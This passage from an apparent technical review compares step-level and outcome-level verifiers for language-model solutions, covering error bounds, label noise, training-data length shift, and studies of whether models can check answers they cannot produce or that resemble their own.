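An outcome verifier makes one estimate for the whole solution, so it has one error $\epsilon$, with a single bias and a single noise term. If the variance of the noise is at most $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$ and the average squared bias is $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$, then

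$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2] \;\le\; \tau_{\text{orm}}^2 + \beta_{\text{orm}}^2$$

Length is absent from this bound only because Lee and colleagues assume a limit on the noise that doesn't depend on length. They don't assume this about the bias, which could well grow with length if outcome verifiers judge long solutions less accurately. The theorem therefore doesn't show that outcome verifiers work well on long solutions.

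The bounds also don't establish how long a solution must be before the outcome verifier is more accurate, and nobody has estimated their real constants. With invented values of $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.005$, the step classifier's squared error is at least $0.02\,T$, or 0.1 at five steps and 0.6 at 30. If the outcome verifier's error were at most 0.5, the theorems would guarantee its advantage only for solutions longer than 25 steps.

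The noise variances are conditional on the full question and solution, but a trained classifier always gives the same solution the same scores. Its noise variance is therefore zero, which breaks the first assumption, unless the variance refers to differences between training runs. The assumption makes more sense for a generative verifier, whose reasoning chains vary from one sample to the next.

### The scores in the experiments

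In the experiments, Lee and colleagues scored a solution by the step classifier's lowest step score, and the theorem about products doesn't carry over to minimums. The lowest estimated score can differ from the lowest true one by no more than the largest error on any single step:

$$\left|\min_t \log \hat u_t - \min_t \log u_t\right| \;\le\; \max_t |\delta_t|$$

A longer solution has more chances to contain one large error, but the errors no longer add up. In the theory, all probabilities also stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so the size of any one error has a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length.

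The false-alarm example applies to the minimum, because with a cut-off of 0.5, one step scoring below 0.5 is enough for the whole solution to be rejected. The example therefore describes the experiments better than the theorem does, at least when the task is to accept or reject solutions.

Best-of-N results are fairly strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism, the adding up of errors, has little effect on which solution a step classifier picks. If this mechanism were holding the classifier back, the classifier should do better when the score comes only from the last step, which involves no combining of step scores. Averaged over the five solvers in the 14-subject experiment, the classifier got 65.4% of questions right with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step and 64.1% with the mean.

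The generative step verifier's score is roughly the share of its ten chains that flag no step, since a chain should end in "Yes" only if every step passed. In the example, a flawless 30-step solution would score about 0.55 on average, well above the 0.18 for a flawed five-step solution. Averaging therefore offsets much of the harm from false alarms that vary between chains, but it can't help when all ten chains flag the same correct step.

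One of the theorems covers an average over chains, but it averages products rather than final verdicts. It relies on the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If the single chains have no bias on the log scale, the averaged score is too high, and the error grows with the length of the solution. Lee and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the verifier rejects long solutions too readily. If the single chains are biased downwards, that bias can cancel the upward effect of averaging.

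### Wrong steps and right answers

The theory does not cover solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues call these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a solver notices its mistake and corrects it. A step verifier that stops at the first error does not evaluate the correction.

Lee and colleagues compared step and outcome verifiers on the "aha" solutions in ProcessBench, which make up 15.3% of the set. The step verifiers got much lower F1 scores. Increasing the backbone from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome verifiers but made the step verifiers worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger step verifiers more closely follow their training data's assumption that everything after an error is wrong.

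A simpler explanation is that the larger step verifiers are better at finding errors. All of these solutions reach the right answer but contain at least one wrong step. The test measures agreement with the answer key, so a verifier that accepts every solution gets a perfect score, while a step verifier that finds every wrong step rejects them all and scores zero.

Many of the "aha" solutions may also contain no recovery. The 15.3% is the 521 of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions in which Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step despite a right final answer. About half of them, 259, are solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. In some of these solutions, the solver may have noticed and fixed a mistake. In others, it may have guessed or reached the right number through a faulty proof, and a verifier should arguably reject those. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that even reasoning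 models, which often recheck their work, mostly confirm their first answer rather than correct it.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test. They collected mathematics solutions with right answers and separated the error-free ones from those in which the solver made a mistake and then corrected it. They measured how often three existing step classifiers accepted each kind and, on another set of 800 solutions, how many of the correct steps each classifier accepted.

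| Step classifier | Error-free solutions accepted (%) | Self-corrected solutions accepted (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 | 97 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 | 35 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 | 38 |

All three step classifiers accept fewer of the self-corrected solutions, but the drop ranges from 10 points to 52, so step classifiers don't have to fail on such solutions. The two with the large drops also flag most correct steps in the 800 solutions as errors, so they may just be too strict. The self-corrected solutions are probably also longer, which would give a strict classifier more chances to reject them.

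If verifiers fail on long solutions because their training ignores every step after the first error, labelling those steps should help. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label them, marking a step wrong if it builds on a mistake and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They then compared a classifier trained on all these labels with one trained only on the labels up to the first error in each solution.

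With 64 solutions per problem, the extra labels raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2% on 500 competition problems and from 20.0% to 23.3%, a gain of one problem, on AIME 2024's 30 problems. When the second classifier got more solutions to make up for the missing labels, it also reached 79.2% on the 500 problems but was two problems behind on AIME. Most of the benefit on the easier set therefore seems to come from having more labels, wherever they are in the solution.

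Outcome verifiers might do well on "aha" solutions for a bad reason, such as remembering the answers to well-known problems. To test for this, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome verifiers' F1 fell sharply, and it fell further with the larger backbone. A verifier that looked only at the answer would have given much the same verdicts as before.

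This control shows that outcome verifiers use the intermediate steps, but not that they check them for errors. Swapping in steps from another solution makes the whole text incoherent, and a verifier could detect that without being able to detect a wrong sign in an equation. Changing one number in one step would be a better test.

### Results by solution length

To test the effect of length directly, Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups, the shortest with one or two steps and the longest with 14 to 162. As the solutions got longer, both kinds of step verifier fell considerably behind the outcome verifiers at judging which to accept and which to reject. Questions with long solutions tend to be harder, but all four verifiers judged the same solutions, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

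They also calculated, for each verifier, the correlation across subjects between the average number of steps and the verifier's gain over majority voting.

| Verifier | Correlation of gain with solution length |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome classifier | 0.316 |
| Step classifier | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome verifier | 0.399 |
| Generative step verifier | −0.608 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is above about 0.53 or below about -0.53. Only the generative step verifier's correlation meets this threshold. The positive correlations for the outcome verifiers could easily be chance, and the step classifier's is close to zero. Lee and colleagues treat all four correlations as support for their theorems, but the theorems give the same kind of bound for both step verifiers, and only the generative one gained less in subjects with long solutions.

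The step classifier can get worse at accepting and rejecting long solutions without getting worse at choosing between them. If the lowest score it gives any step falls as solutions get longer, more sound solutions will drop below the cut-off of 0.5. But best-of-N selection compares solutions to the same question, which tend to be similar in length, so a general fall in scores matters much less. A lower cut-off for longer solutions might fix part of the problem without retraining the classifier.

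*OPV* (2025) instead summarises the solver's reasoning, dropping detours and repetition, and then checks the steps of the summary. In the false-alarm example, cutting 30 steps to eight would raise the chance of accepting a flawless solution from 0.55 to 0.85. The risk is that the summary omits or corrects a mistake in the original solution.

### Noisy labels and missing chains

Longer solutions are also more likely to contain label errors. If a labeller wrongly faults 5% of correct steps, a flawless five-step solution gets entirely correct labels 77% of the time, but a flawless 30-step solution does so only 21% of the time. A step classifier trains on a solution only up to the first step labelled incorrect, so a false label also removes every later step from training. On average, the classifier would train on only about 16 of the 30 steps.

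Lee and colleagues flipped labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label in those solutions. This reduced the step classifier's performance more than the generative step verifier's. They tested the verifiers only on grade-school problems from ProcessBench and did not run a similar experiment on MMLU-Pro, where the label errors are probably not random.

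Automatic labels based on sampled continuations become less consistent between models as solutions get longer. Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions using two different models to finish them, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Some continuations succeed only by repairing a wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to detect these repairs and no longer counting such continuations as successes.

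The generative step verifier is less sensitive to random noise, but its training data over-represents short solutions because consensus filtering keeps a chain only if every step verdict matches its label. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, 77% of chains for flawless five-step solutions survive, but only 21% of those for flawless 30-step solutions. A pool split equally between the two lengths before filtering would be 78% five-step solutions afterwards. The filter for the generative outcome verifier compares only one verdict per chain, so it doesn't penalise length in this way.

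Lee and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average change in length, in steps, that would give the training solutions the same distribution of lengths as the test solutions. The distance was 0.202 before filtering. The table shows the results after filtering, including those with the two attempted fixes, Gemini's new step labels and the filter that no longer required a match at every step. The last column is for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B.

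| Training data | Chains surviving the filter (%) | Distance from test lengths | Best-of-16 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative outcome verifier | 51.1 | 0.532 | 70.0 |
| Generative step verifier | 28.0 | 3.083 | 64.3 |
| Generative step verifier, new labels | 44.0 | 3.265 | 64.8 |
| Generative step verifier, relaxed filter | 45.5 | 2.001 | 64.8 |

The shift is largest in technical subjects. For the generative step verifier, it is 12.7 in engineering, 6.9 in chemistry and 6.0 in physics, but only 0.7 in psychology and 0.6 in history. This verifier's gain over majority voting tends to be smaller in subjects with a larger shift (correlation −0.625). The other three verifiers' gains correlate only weakly with the shift in their own training data.

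This correlation may largely repeat the finding for length, because the filter removes the most where solutions are long. Engineering could also account for much of the correlation, since its distance is almost twice that of any other subject.

The attempted fixes are better evidence, and they count against the length shift as the main cause. The relaxed filter cut the distance by about a third and the new labels slightly increased it, yet each raised accuracy by half a point. If missing long solutions were the main problem, the relaxed filter should have helped more than the new labels. But the relaxed filter still left a distance of 2.0, nearly four times the outcome verifier's, so a fix that removed the shift entirely might do more.

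In the mathematics experiment, filtering instead reduced the distance for the generative step verifier, from 2.760 to 1.600, presumably because PRM800K's solutions are longer than the test solutions and the filter removed the longest. The generative step verifier's better results in mathematics fit the idea that the length shift hurts it elsewhere, but PRM800K's human labels could explain them just as well.

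### Separating the causes

Written checking probably doesn't cause the failures on long solutions. Like the generative step verifier, the generative outcome verifier writes checks, is instructed to work step by step, and learned from the same teacher model, yet it kept its advantage in subjects with long solutions. The main difference is that the outcome verifier gives one verdict after reading the whole solution, so it can flag a step as a possible error and later withdraw the flag.

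Khalifa and colleagues noticed that when ThinkPRM, which writes its verdicts in sequence, judged a step incorrect, it became more likely to judge later steps incorrect as well. They attribute this failure to the way language models generate text, with each new word depending on those before it, but they don't report how often it happens. Some of this increase may be justified, since a step that builds on a mistake is often wrong too.

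This interference does little harm when the verifier scores whole solutions, because the first "incorrect" verdict is enough to reject the solution. It matters more when every step needs a verdict, for example to train a solver to recover from its mistakes. It would also violate the theorem's assumption that distant errors are unrelated, but the lower bound would still hold because errors that reinforce one another only increase the total.

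Step-level scoring is a more likely cause of the false rejections, since the step classifier also has trouble accepting long solutions, even though it writes nothing and needs no consensus filtering. Like the generative step verifier, it treats a whole solution as wrong if any step is bad. For the classifier, this rule seems to do little harm in best-of-N selection.

Scoring a solution by its worst step also doesn't ensure that a verifier checks each step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a step classifier using only the correctness of final answers, and took the highest error probability at any step as its prediction for the solution. The classifier soon became an outcome verifier. It made a meaningful prediction at the last step and gave the same uninformative value at all the others. At the last step it had the whole solution as input, so it didn't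 need to judge the earlier steps. Jia and colleagues avoided this with a weighted average in which every step has some influence.

The generative step verifier is particularly weak in technical subjects. The step classifier uses the same scoring rule but doesn't show this pattern, which suggests that the weakness comes from the generative step verifier's training data. However, the two fixes together leave most of the gap between the generative step verifier and the generative outcome verifier unexplained. Part of the remaining gap may come from the mismatch between step labels and what best-of-N rewards.

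Retraining the generative outcome verifier only on solutions that passed the step-level filter would show how much the missing long solutions matter. The retrained verifier would see as few long solutions as the generative step verifier did, but would still give one verdict at the end. If its accuracy fell to about 64%, the missing solutions would explain the gap. If it stayed near 70%, the cause would have to be the step labels or the rule of stopping at the first error.

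## Whether models can check what they cannot solve

Language models that solve problems well also tend to be good at checking other models' solutions to them. Either inherited knowledge or greater general ability could explain this, but the relationship is much weaker within a single model than between models.

The evidence comes from prompted models, which are told to check a solution but have not been trained as verifiers. It therefore covers only what a generative verifier can do before training. Training may add a lot, as it did for ThinkPRM in mathematics. It could also weaken the link between solving and checking, for example by teaching a poor solver to look for errors it used to miss. Most of these models also give one verdict on a whole solution, so they resemble generative outcome verifiers more than step verifiers.

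### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers. The problems were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, and 901 language-reasoning questions, which include logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Its share of correct attempts measured its solving ability, and the average share across all the models on a problem measured that problem's difficulty.

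Each verifier then judged eight solutions per problem from each solver, half of them correct where possible. It wrote an explanation and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a verifier that accepts everything or guesses at random scores 0.5.

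Over all problems, balanced accuracy rose with solving ability in almost a straight line for mathematics and knowledge, and a little less regularly for language reasoning. The pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty:

- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.
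- On hard problems (10% to 30%), balanced accuracy in mathematics rose at first and then levelled off at around 0.65. In knowledge and language reasoning it stayed flat, and in language reasoning it was below 0.5, which is worse than chance.
- On easy problems (80% to 90%), the relationship was linear among verifiers that solved up to about 90% of them. Above that, small differences in solving ability came with large differences in checking.

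The flat line for hard knowledge questions is hard to reconcile with the inheritance hypothesis, which predicts that models with more knowledge should check better. The two are consistent only if the models had about equally little knowledge relevant to these questions, or if those with more didn't use it.

The correlations are uncertain because they come from only 15 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.97, and one of 0.85 has an interval from 0.60 to 0.95. The correlations for hard and easy problems were below 0.85. Models can also differ most in solving ability when their average is near 50%, and a wider spread in ability tends to raise a correlation by itself.

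A high correlation can also go with a small effect. In one of the paper's examples, which uses mathematics problems of medium difficulty, a verifier that solves about 80% of the problems has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and one that solves about 50% has a balanced accuracy of 0.70.

### Checking by solving again

Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. *Variation in Verification* attributes the drop to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, which leads them to reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong.

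In one example, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model answered correctly. GPT-4o's check of the solution counted only one specific ball out of six as correct, gave the probability as 1/5 (its own argument implies 1/6), and rejected the correct answer.

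To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's checks of 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The mechanism is therefore common, but it doesn't account for the other 61%. The count also doesn't establish that the mistake caused the rejection, because a model already inclined to reject might write faulty reasoning to match.

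Outside knowledge can also lead a verifier to reject a correct answer. One logic question states that platypuses are mammals without teeth and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The expected answer is "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out a mammal that is also a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer in favour of "no", which follows only with the added fact that no mammal is a reptile.

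A simple model shows how well a verifier would do if it always solved the problem again. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier's own answer is right, and let $q$ be the probability that, when it is wrong, it matches the solver's wrong answer. The verifier accepts a solution only if the answers match, so

$$\text{TPR} = p, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1-(1-p)\,q$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(1 + p - (1-p)\,q\big)$$

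On a multiple-choice question with $k$ options, $q$ is $1/(k-1)$ if the wrong answers are spread evenly. Balanced accuracy is then above 0.5 only if $p$ is above $1/k$, so the verifier has to answer the question correctly more often than random guessing would.

This explains the results below chance. Some language-reasoning questions have three options, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time, but the models solved the hard ones less than 30% of the time on average. A verifier that never solves such a question accepts no correct solutions and rejects about half of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. (The paper attributes the rejections to cases where the two wrong answers match, but a match would lead to acceptance.) MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that solves 20% of them still does twice as well as guessing.

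In mathematics, wrong answers can be almost anything, so $q$ should be small and balanced accuracy should be close to $(1+p)/2$. The table compares this prediction with approximate figures from the paper.

| Mathematics problems | Verifier | Share it solves | Predicted balanced accuracy | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard (solved 20–30% of the time on average) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
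| Hard | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Medium (40–50%) | A weaker model | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Qwen3-32B does worse at checking solutions than it would by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. If 30% of its wrong answers matched the solver's, the predicted score for this method would fall to 0.74 on hard problems, close to what it achieved, but only to 0.87 on medium ones. It can evidently solve many problems whose solutions it misjudges.

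### Why better solvers are harder to check

Verifiers catch fewer errors when the solver is stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, and compared one incorrect solution from each solver, so harder problems can't explain the difference. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same decline, in all three areas.

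Another example in the paper shows that a verifier can miss an error on a problem it can solve. Two people each pick a number from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 of the 36 combinations) or both are 2 (one more), so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly but then also counted the ones with an odd sum and got a probability of 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o omitted the case where both numbers are 2, reasoned consistently from there and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B described that solution as "logically sound".

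A weak solver's mistakes are often easy to spot, as Llama's mistake was. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers in 98,782 incorrect solutions, and found fewer of them in those from stronger solvers. A verifier can detect a contradiction with little knowledge of the subject, but it has to work through the problem itself to find a missing case.

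Errors in the answer keys may exaggerate the decline, since a strong solver is more likely to be right where the key is wrong. Verifiers may also give higher scores to solutions that resemble their own, which could affect the results for two Qwen models.

Solver strength complicates transfer tests. Khalifa and colleagues used different solvers for physics and code, and changing the solver can alter how many errors a verifier catches as much as changing the subject can. Solver strength could also explain why Chen and colleagues' mathematics-trained classifier helped the strongest coding model least.

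Solver strength also limits how much a better verifier can help. Zhou and colleagues measured the verifier gain, the accuracy of the solutions a verifier accepts minus the solver's accuracy. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gain was largest for weak and medium solvers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, checking cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For strong solvers, and for very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was hardly better than Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier, because neither helped much.

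Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, also caught fewer errors made by stronger solvers. Unlike the other models, they caught more errors on easier problems. Long reasoning may give a verifier more chance to use what it can work out for itself.

### General ability or knowledge of the subject

Comparing models can't establish that knowledge of a subject makes a verifier good at checking work in that subject. A larger model usually has more legal knowledge than a smaller one, but it also processes long texts more reliably and makes fewer reasoning errors, and any of these differences could improve its checking.

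One way around this is to look at the questions a single model gets right and wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models answer questions and then judge answers by three other, generally weaker models. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, $J$ be 1 if its verdict is correct, and $A$ be 1 if the answer it judges is correct. They computed the partial correlation

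$$r_{GJ\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

which measures how closely answering and judging go together once the correctness of the judged answer is held fixed. This control matters because judges accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 points higher than the share that was correct.

The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and test set, and never above 0.5. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.06 to 0.38 on grade-school mathematics. The grade-school figures are unreliable because some judges made almost no mistakes of their own on those problems. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging is largely independent of answering.

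That conclusion is too strong, because a small correlation between two yes-or-no results can reflect a sizeable difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 80% of answers. Leaving aside the control for $A$, a correlation of 0.25 would mean its verdicts are right about 86% of the time on questions it can answer and 65% of the time on those it can't.

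The correlations are still much lower than they would be if judges always solved the question again. If the same judge did that, half of the judged answers were correct, and 30% of the judge's wrong answers matched the other model's, the partial correlation would be about 0.78. That figure would be lower if the judge's answer changed between attempts, but the observed values suggest that judges often rely on something other than their own answer. When Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer in the prompt, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

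The judge stays the same, so differences in general ability can't explain these correlations, but differences in question difficulty can. A confusingly worded question is hard both to answer and to judge, so knowledge may explain even less of the correlations.

In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) removed differences in knowledge by putting all the necessary facts in a passage. Two models answered questions about the passages and then judged their own answers. On three of four test sets, they were more accurate at answering than at judging.

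A model that accepted all of its own answers would judge correctly exactly as often as it answered correctly. If the two figures are plain accuracies on the same questions, the models would have judged more accurately on those three test sets by accepting every answer.

By a measure of their internal activity, the models also attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. Training them to answer made them accept too many answers when judging, and training them to judge made their own answers worse. A model can therefore have the facts it needs and still check badly. The experiment only had models judge their own answers, which they may find harder to fault than another model's.

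Zhou and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. Models differ in which of MMLU-Pro's subjects they are best at. Let $c_{ms}$ be the accuracy with which model $m$ checks solutions in subject $s$, and $g_{ms}$ its accuracy at solving problems there. One could fit

$$c_{ms} = a_m + b_s + \gamma\, g_{ms}$$

where $a_m$ absorbs the model's general ability and $b_s$ the difficulty of checking the subject. If $\gamma$ is positive, models check better in the subjects where they are unusually strong, as inheritance predicts. If it is close to zero, general ability would explain most of the correlation. There are only about 85 questions per subject, so the estimate would be noisy.

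### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

A model can sometimes judge whether an answer is correct even when it can't produce that answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They tested whether each model could give the facts when asked and whether it could judge statements about them as true or false. The models learned to judge the statements first, sometimes while they could still produce almost none of the facts.

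Commercial models show this gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. So for at least 30% of the games, it accepted the right score but didn't produce it when asked. A verifier that checked each score by solving the problem again would accept only about half of the right ones.

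In an earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues found that models sometimes correctly judged answers to trivia questions they could not answer themselves. The researchers saw this as a reason to doubt the judgements. A more favourable explanation, at least for simple facts, is that a model may recognise the right answer without being able to recall it.

These results distinguish solving from checking, but they are consistent with inheritance, because a model must still have learned a fact to recognise it. Solving accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a verifier knows. In medicine or law, a model may fail to recall a rule but still notice when a solution misstates it.

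Models can also fail to reject outdated answers, which matters in those subjects. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as true. A verifier might likewise accept an outdated dosage or legal rule.

### Newer models and harder problems

More recent models still differ mainly in how many errors they catch. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 23 models prompted to judge these steps, the weaker ones accepted nearly all of them. The harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates was 86% for GPT-5 and 25% for GPT-4.1. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics were generally also better at checking it, and Pandit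 and colleagues suggest that checking may require some minimum solving ability.

They also report that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, and conclude that checking is easier than solving. But a model that accepted every step would score the same on both, so it only has to catch a few errors, with fewer false alarms, to score higher at checking.

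Reasoning for longer improved checking. gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, scored 60% on individual steps with low reasoning effort and 71% with high. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short checks made almost no difference. But Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't make GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 better overall at either recalling or checking facts. Longer checks may help much less in subjects that depend on recall, because a verifier can't work out the score of a basketball game the way it can work out a missing step in a proof.

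A model's lead in solving problems can be larger than its lead in checking solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The small models were about as likely as the large ones to reject a sound proof, but 13 percentage points more likely to accept a flawed one. Some repeated the proof's faulty argument, and others filled a gap in the proof without reporting it.

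Better instructions removed much of the difference. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that made a small model check a proof in different ways, for instance by repairing the proof and rejecting it if the repair was substantial. They then accepted a proof if it passed at least eight of twelve such checks. On one test set, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model's knowledge hadn't changed, so a good part of its weakness must have come from how it checked proofs.

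Prompts matter for the largest models too. A strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27 points, mainly because the model rejected more sound proofs. The generative step verifier had the same problem with long solutions.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested verification outside mathematics in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare AI agents' attempts at computer tasks. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the model picked the successful one about 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 78% when they scored each attempt using the model's probabilities over 20 grades instead of a single grade.

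In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two queries' outputs. In the failed one, it never made this comparison on the real database. Flash could recognise the better attempt from this difference without being able to write the faster query itself.

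Research proposals contain fewer signs of this kind. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton found that even strong models were poor at judging AI safety proposals.

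## Whether verifiers accept the errors they would make themselves

Language models accept more wrong solutions when the solver's work resembles their own. This may be partly because strong solvers make mistakes that are hard for anyone to catch, but some of the effect remains when researchers control for accuracy. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompted models, not trained verifiers.

A shared blind spot is an error that both the solver and the verifier miss. In the cylinder problem, the solver forgot the rotation and got 7.7 m/s instead of 6.3. A verifier that knows no mechanics can only guess whether 7.7 is right, but one that would also forget the rotation does worse than guessing, because it accepts 7.7 and rejects 6.3. Another verifier with just as many gaps in its knowledge of physics might still catch the error if it remembers the rotation. Experimenters therefore have to compare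 different pairs of solver and verifier to find shared blind spots.

### A model's own work, its family's and other families'

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared such pairs among 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sorted the models into seven Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, counting base models (trained only to predict text) separately from versions with further training. The nine test sets were:

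- three kinds of generated problem: Sudoku, logical formulas to satisfy, and products of 4×4 matrices
- two sets of school mathematics, GSM8K and AIME
- four sets of knowledge questions: CommonsenseQA, GPQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU

Each verifier generated written reasoning followed by a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It evaluated its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

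Lu and colleagues measured the results by verifier gain. Suppose someone samples solutions until the verifier accepts one. Let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A new solution is both correct and accepted with probability $at$, and both incorrect and accepted with probability $(1-a)f$. The accepted solution is therefore correct with probability

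$$\text{precision} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

and subtracting the solver's accuracy gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at+(1-a)f}$$

The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. It shrinks to zero as the solver's accuracy approaches 100%.

Here is an invented example with a solver that is right 80% of the time.

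| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions accepted | 95% | 70% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy of accepted solutions | 0.76 / 0.92 = 82.6% | 0.56 / 0.60 = 93.3% |
| Verifier gain | 2.6 points | 13.3 points |

The strict verifier is less accurate but gives five times the gain. It needs more samples, about 1.7 per accepted solution instead of 1.1.

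In a test with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, pairs with a higher calculated verifier gain improved more. But the formula pools all the problems, so it can overstate the improvement. If a solver always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, a perfect verifier has a gain of 50 points, yet resampling improves nothing. Verifier gain is therefore better for ranking pairs than for predicting how much they will improve.

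Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the incorrect solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

Differences between the solvers could produce much of this pattern. A strong model's own solutions contain fewer errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch. Most of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker, so it would gain less from checking itself even if it treated all solutions alike. A fairer test would keep the solver fixed and compare two equally able verifiers, one from the solver's family and one from outside it.

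Some pairs labeled "cross-family" share a backbone, because the DeepSeek models here are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. This probably makes the measured effect of family smaller than the true effect.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly by converting each solution into a vector with a text-embedding model and comparing the vectors. Across 132 pairs of smaller models, verifiers accepted more incorrect solutions when the solver's text was more like their own. For pairs from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave the same two results. For pairs from the same family, however, the gain rose very slightly with similarity on this second measure.

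Two models' solutions can look alike because both models write at length or because both are usually right, so similar text does not show that the models make the same errors.

### What is left after a model has checked itself

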